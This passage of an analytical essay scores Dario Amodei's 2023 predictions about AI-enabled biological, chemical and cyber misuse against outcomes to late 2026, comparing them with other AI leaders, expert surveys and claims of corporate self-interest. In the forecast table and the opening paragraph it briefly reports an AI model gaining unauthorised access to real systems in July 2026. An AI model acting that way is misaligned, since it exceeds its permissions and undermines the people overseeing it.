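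The range runs to the end of 2028, so this forecast is also open. The unauthorised access of July 2026 is some evidence for it, but a model that breaks into a system is still far from being able to survive there indefinitely. Claude Opus 4.8 remained below Anthropic's next biological threshold in 2026. Anthropic has also rewritten its thresholds since Amodei spoke to Klein, so even a clear announcement in 2027 or 2028 might not refer to what he meant.

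### Eighteen months to regulate

In an October 2024 post, Anthropic wrote that governments should "urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" because the chance to prevent the risks in advance was "closing fast". The eighteen months ended in April 2026. In the same post, Anthropic conceded that the uplift from its models was "still relatively small" and that "we don't know exactly when the real dangers will arrive".

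The deadline was advice, so it can't be true or false, but it implies that the dangers would be serious by about spring 2026. That was accurate for hacking, since Mythos Preview arrived in the first half of that year. It was less accurate for biology, since in June Amodei still placed those risks in the future.

Governments did part of what Anthropic had asked. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois, supported by the company in 2025 and early 2026, that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He had told Fridman that he would be worried if 2025 ended and "we've still done nothing about this". By that standard there was some progress. But in June 2026 he called governments' early steps "at least a year out of step" with the technology, and asked for binding tests and a power to block dangerous models.

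His account of the delay does not quite match the record. He wrote in 2026 that nobody in 2023 and 2024 could foresee exactly how the risks would appear, so laws written then might have missed the real dangers, and that Anthropic had therefore chosen transparency as the right approach for the time. But in July 2023 he had urged the Senate to require developers to test all new models and meet set standards before release, which is close to what he proposed three years later. He did not tell the senators that the form of the danger was too uncertain for such a law.

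### Amodei's own verdict

In early 2026, Amodei thought progress had matched his expectations, give or take a year or two. He was most surprised by how few people recognised how far it had come.

This is a fair description of the general trend. Models improved at roughly the pace he had projected, while many well-informed people had expected them to stall. But for a forecast of two to three years, a margin of two years either way would count any date between July 2023 and July 2028 as correct. The biological forecast may need that margin to count as correct, though the hacking forecast does not.

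The forecasts are also not fully independent, because nearly all of them follow from one belief, that more computing power and data would keep making models better at almost everything. If that belief was right, Amodei was likely to be right about conversation, programming and hacking together. These successes are good evidence that he understood the trend, but weaker evidence that he can tell when a particular skill will become dangerous. He told Patel in 2023 that he had been right about some things but wrong about most of his theoretical expectations, and that being right about even 10% put a person well ahead of many others.

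Amodei's largest forecast is not yet due. At the Council he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer. In January 2026, Semafor reported his view that AI able to transform the world could be two years away. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described the world as "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but cautioned that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". By June he thought such AI likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer". All three timelines allow for early 2028, and this is one of the few forecasts on the list with both a probability and a date.

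| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale misuse in cybersecurity | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Spying campaign run mostly by AI; Mythos Preview | Hit on ability, less clear on scale |
| The same in chemistry | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Companies could not rule it out; no material uplift in Amazon's trial | Not shown |
| The same in nuclear technology | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Material uplift only for radiological weapons | Not shown |
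| "Extraordinary insights" across science | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | HAWK three days late, famous mathematical problems three to four months late | Slightly late and too broad |
| A model that seems like an educated person | August 2023 | August 2025 to August 2026 | Near expert scores on hard science questions by September 2024 | Hit, probably early |
| Risks from autonomous models soon after misuse | July 2023 | No date; perhaps 2026 to 2028 | Unauthorised access to real systems, reported in July 2026 | Open, with early signs |
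| ASL-4 | April 2024 | 2025 to 2028 | Opus 4.8 below the next biological threshold | Open |
| ASL-3 | November 2024 and March 2025 | 2025 | Safeguards active from May 2025 | Hit for the safeguards, ability not shown |
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | True at Anthropic and some customers by early 2026 | Partial hit |
| AI writes essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | "Most of the code" at major AI companies in June 2026 | Miss, though he said "may" |
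| Models that match Nobel Prize winners | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | | Not yet due |

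## What did other company leaders and outside forecasters expect?

Apparently no other head of a leading AI company gave a date for biological misuse in 2023. Several of them mentioned the danger, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed it. Models matched experts on written tests years earlier than biologists and forecasters outside the companies expected. Both groups also expected models to help beginners in a laboratory far more than a trial found.

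### What Altman told the Senate

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May 2023, ten weeks before Amodei appeared before the same Senate subcommittee. Altman proposed that the government license AI models above some level of ability, and Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to say which abilities he meant. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman would have preferred to send an answer later, but he suggested two thresholds off the cuff: a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and "a model that could help create novel biological agents".

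He gave no date for either. He told another senator that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, and that the far more powerful systems he wanted one for might "take a long time". In Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*, a reporter asked him for an example of "scary AI", and he again mentioned the design of novel pathogens without giving a date.

These remarks can't be scored as forecasts, but they set a higher standard than Amodei's. A model would satisfy Amodei's warning if it helped a beginner do what experts already can. Altman spoke of new biological agents, which OpenAI later placed under Critical, its level above High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in June 2025 that "we're not yet in the world" where AI creates completely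 unknown biological threats. So models had not met the standard Altman gave the Senate a month before OpenAI activated its High safeguards.

### OpenAI's two notices

OpenAI came closer to a dated forecast in 2025. On 25 February, it wrote in *Deep research*, a safety report on a version of ChatGPT that searches the web at length, that several tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross that line "in the near future". On 18 June, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that "upcoming" models would reach High capability, though its leading model, o3, had not yet done so. Heidecke told Axios that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it, but the company gave no exact timeframe.

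OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High on 17 July, 142 days after the first notice and 29 days after the second. Both notices are hits under the precaution reading, but they required little foresight because OpenAI knew which models it was preparing to release and decided for itself whether the threshold applied. By mid-June, it was very probably already testing ChatGPT agent.

The notices remain unconfirmed under the stricter readings. OpenAI had forecast that a model would cross the threshold, but in July it reported only that it lacked definitive evidence either way. In June it had acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would go about making a weapon.

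### Suleyman, Hassabis and the letter of June 2026

In a September 2023 podcast interview, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and now heads Microsoft AI, described engineered pathogens as the darkest scenario. The next month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and the newspaper listed help with biological weapons among the dangers he had in mind. Both men described how bad the danger could be without saying when it would come.

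On 4 June 2026 both joined Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence on what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed", but saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode".

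Amodei signed this joint letter seven weeks before his forecast window closed. In 2023 he had told senators that the danger was likely to come within that window, but the letter described it as still in the future. The wording may be milder than Amodei's own opinion, because it had to suit every signatory, including Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. However, it matches what Amodei wrote in his essay the same month.

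| Who | When | Danger named | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2023 | Help in creating new biological agents | None |
| Suleyman | September 2023 | Engineered pathogens | None |
| Hassabis | October 2023 | Help with biological weapons | None |
| OpenAI | February 2025 | Meaningful help for novices with known threats | "In the near future" |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Same | "Upcoming" models |
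| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman and Wang | June 2026 | Weaker knowledge barriers | None |

Leaders apparently talk about the danger more bluntly in private. On 24 July 2026, the day before the window closed, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that its journalists ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. The journalists called this plausible but not likely. The leaders' answers are no use for scoring, because they are anonymous and because people can worry most about an event they consider improbable if it would kill enough people.

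### LeCun and Meta

LeCun argued the opposite in a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. He said that a language model does not help someone make a biological weapon if that person already has a search engine and a library. He added that building the weapon is much harder than people think, even with instructions, and that a model would not help with that part. He also said that even governments avoid biological weapons because they could not protect their own populations from them.

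Some evidence supported him. RAND's 2023 planning experiment found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model. Meta reported a similar result in its July 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. Pairs of people with little or moderate training had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, and those with the model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk. Both experiments tested models that were weak by the standards of 2025.

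LeCun gave no probability or time limit. His claims were about language models in general, so they can also be checked against later models. In that respect they were bolder than Amodei's.

LeCun's first argument failed within about a year. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners with models were right more than three times as often as beginners without them, who could search the whole internet. But that study used written problems, and LeCun had put more weight on practical work. The evidence on practical work has favoured him, because beginners with models in the Active Site trial did no better than the others at completing the core tasks. But the later review by SecureBio and RAND found that wrong advice had caused many of the failures, so the trial did not test LeCun's claim that even good advice would not be enough.

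If LeCun's dismissal is treated as a probability of about 5%, whether he or Amodei scores better depends on the reading. Under the precaution reading, the event happened, so LeCun does worse, with a Brier score of 0.90 against 0.25 for Amodei's 50-50 forecast. If the event is judged not to have happened under the uplift reading, LeCun does better, scoring almost zero against Amodei's 0.25. Under the harm reading, LeCun is right so far, though a few years without such harm are weak evidence for him. Under the capability reading, he was right that models would not supply everything an attacker needs by mid-2026, but he badly underestimated how much they would supply.

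Others held LeCun's view. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who acknowledged in July 2025 that some people "might think that biorisk is not real" and believe that models offer only what a search would find. Meta's position had begun to shift by then. In February 2025 the company published a safety framework under which serious help with chemical or biological weapons could be a reason to withhold a model. LeCun left at the end of that year, and Wang, Meta's most senior AI executive, signed the 2026 letter, endorsing a concern that LeCun had dismissed.

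### What outside experts expected

Between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups considered biological risk less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons.

The same organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, later ran what it calls the largest study of expert opinion on language models and biological weapons. In Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached one of 13 levels of ability by early 2026.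 The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

| What the experts had to assume | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
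| The same, but with misuse safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts' median was slightly lower for the third row than for the second, which is odd. A high mark on a written test is indirect evidence that AI could help someone in a laboratory, whereas the third row assumes that it does help, and on an enormous scale, so the experts should presumably have found it more alarming. The discrepancy probably arose because people find it hard to keep such small probabilities consistent, though the experts may instead have read the test result as a sign of rapid progress in general. The institute's figures are better evidence that experts expected a severalfold increase than of its exact size.

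### How wrong were they about the date?

The median respondent thought that AI would not match the best virologists until after 2030. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. In April 2025, SecureBio found that o3 already matched the best virologists, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. A product on sale could probably almost do the same around the time the survey ended, because OpenAI's deep research ran on an early version of o3 and OpenAI published its report on it in February 2025.

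Amodei did far better on this point. In 2023 he gave roughly even odds that models would supply all the missing knowledge by 2025 or 2026, a harder standard than beating virologists on a written test. The specialists had an extra year and a half of evidence and still expected the easier milestone to take until the next decade. They knew the biology, but most had no particular reason to follow how fast AI models were improving.

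TIME claimed in its headline that AI could now make pandemics five times more likely. The condition had come true, so by the experts' own account their estimate should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. A later survey by the institute suggests that their colleagues' estimates did not rise. Some time after August 2025, the institute asked 77 other forecasters and experts a nearly identical question about 2028. Their median answer was again 0.3%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

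The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the second had a larger share of superforecasters and its definition also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But if the experts had believed that passing the test would make the danger five times as great, the second survey should still have shown some sign of the increase.

Other estimates of the risk are higher. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. That increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed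 the work reached similar median estimates, with high uncertainty.

In July 2026 Axios reported on a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Respondents gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and mass harm would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 even with efforts to reduce the risk, and more than 20% without them. Either $100 billion in damage or a million deaths could count as a catastrophe, and the category was not limited to biology, so a cyberattack might qualify. The 12% figure therefore cannot be compared directly with the epidemic estimates, though it works out to roughly 3% a year, ten times the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline.

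### What they expected from beginners in the laboratory

The same 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) also predicted the result of the Active Site trial before learning what it was.

| Median forecast | Beginners with only the internet | Beginners with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
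| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected models to more than double the success rate, but the models did not raise it at all. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both groups, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn. However, the samples were small, and none of the differences between the types of forecaster was statistically significant.

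Experts therefore underestimated how quickly models would learn virology and overestimated how much models with that knowledge would help with lab work. Amodei was right about the speed, but if "greatly widen" meant anything like what these respondents had in mind, he also overestimated the help.

When the institute told them the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also asked what they would estimate if 25% of beginners with models succeeded in a trial, compared with only 5% of those without. The median answer was 0.7%. They estimated that even a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, time and a wish to kill.

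The forecasters did not expect such a gain soon. They predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of beginners with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the gain in 2030, four years after Amodei's window closed, would still be less than 15 percentage points, a reasonable minimum for his phrase. Similar forecasters had missed the date of the virology result by more than five years, and SecureBio's reviewers expect future trials to find more uplift. But this time the forecasters had seen a laboratory result before they answered.

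### Who accused the companies of self-interest?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies gain from warning about their own products. A warning may advertise the product, since a model that could help build a weapon must be powerful. It may also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. And it gives companies that keep their models closed an argument against those that release theirs.

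The second suspicion came up at Altman's hearing in May 2023. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who testified beside him, warned of "regulatory capture", in which rules appear strict but mostly "keep out the little players". Marcus did not accuse Altman of this, and said he agreed with everything Altman had just told the senators. Altman had asked Congress to put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and to spare start-ups and open-source developers. But Hendrix records that Altman had also said having only a few companies at the frontier had benefits, because there would be fewer to watch.

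In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of lobbying on a massive scale and trying to capture the regulation of their industry. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, said the same month that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulation. A month later, when Anthropic reported the spying campaign that had used Claude, LeCun told a worried senator that people were scaring him with dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence.

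Most of these accusations were about AI risk in general. LeCun's last one was about hacking, the part of Amodei's 2023 warning that has most clearly come true. The suspicion may still have some basis, but the hacking case shows that someone can be right about a company's interests and wrong to infer that its warning is false.

### How well does the charge fit?

The charge that OpenAI used biological risk to obtain strict regulation fits 2023 better than it fits the company's later conduct. A company with hundreds of lawyers can obtain a licence more easily than others can, whatever exemptions its chief executive proposes for them. But on 8 May 2025 Altman returned to Congress and urged senators not to let ill-considered rules slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). Six weeks later OpenAI issued its plainest biological warning, so it was arguing against strict regulation at about the same time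 as it was warning of the risk. A critic could answer that a company which warns the public and then offers its own safeguards is trying to avoid regulation. That is possible, but a theory that fits requests for and against regulation equally well explains little about either.

The letter of June 2026 asked for a law requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders, which would cost the AI companies almost nothing. Several heads of DNA companies also signed. Many of the largest DNA firms already screen voluntarily, so a legal requirement would mainly burden competitors that don't. That gives these firms a commercial interest in the measure, but it may still be a good one, and biosecurity specialists have wanted it for decades.

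Outsiders also reached the conclusion about closed models that suits Anthropic and OpenAI. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the experts thought that keeping frontier models closed, protecting them against misuse and screening DNA orders would together return the risk almost to its starting level. They judged these measures as a package, so the study does not show how much of the benefit comes from keeping models closed.

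Defenders of the companies usually cite the cost of the safeguards and the concern of independent experts as evidence of sincerity. The cost is weak evidence because it was limited when Anthropic first activated ASL-3. However, Heidecke told Axios that catching 99% of harmful uses would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". A company interested only in publicity would probably not set itself a public standard that it was so likely to miss.

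In July 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an independent non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, warned in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* that advances in AI "are likely to lower barriers" for people who want to cause harm with biology, and could give them troubleshooting help as well as knowledge. This is close to Amodei's argument, but the statement doesn't include his date.

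The expert survey was not completely independent. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote it, and was testing AI models on the virology questions while the respondents were forecasting the result. SecureBio has also tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI. Biosecurity specialists like him have no product to sell, but they work on this danger for a living, and a sceptic can fairly say that they are more likely than other scientists to think biosecurity important.

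### The sceptics' interests

People who denied the danger had interests of their own. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, and it would have had to change that strategy if lawmakers had believed Amodei, who had urged Congress to challenge the advocates of open release. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the danger was negligible, and Meta's own experiment found no significant uplift. He later left to found a company developing an alternative to language models, which gave him a new reason to stress what language models cannot do. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined an administration that favoured light regulation.

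Dismissing every forecast made with a commercial motive would rule out nearly everyone in the industry, on both sides. LeCun had held his opinion of language models for years and argued it in detail, and Amodei had worried about dangerous AI before he had a company. But their sincerity is not evidence of whether a beginner can grow a virus with a chatbot's help.

### What does a motive show?

A company's motive for issuing a warning can make the warning worthless as evidence without making it false. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and then hears a warning from a company that would have issued it either way. The observer has learned nothing about the danger and should stay at 20%. Many critics instead treat the company's interest as a reason to lower the estimate to about 5%, which would make sense only if companies were more likely to warn of dangers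 that do not exist than of those that do.

Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests. The heads of five AI developers signed a letter that called the evidence mixed, although they would have had a stronger case for urgent action if they had written that models already enabled beginners to make weapons. Meta's experiment on Llama 3, by contrast, gave the result that Meta needed, so outsiders should want someone else to repeat it.

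The large error on the virology test came from outside forecasters, who expected slower progress than occurred. The median respondent in the study by Williams and colleagues put the milestone after 2030, but o3 had met it by April 2025. AI companies might be expected to err in the other direction, exaggerating how fast their models are improving to impress customers.

The biosecurity experts and virologists who forecast the results of the Active Site trial also overestimated how much a chatbot would help a beginner in a laboratory, though they weren't selling one. If Amodei made the same mistake, the trial doesn't show a bias peculiar to the companies. Commercial interest may still have affected how often and how firmly he gave the warning. That possibility mattered most in July 2023, when he offered senators private briefings instead of published scores, which left anyone who distrusted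 his company with little other evidence.
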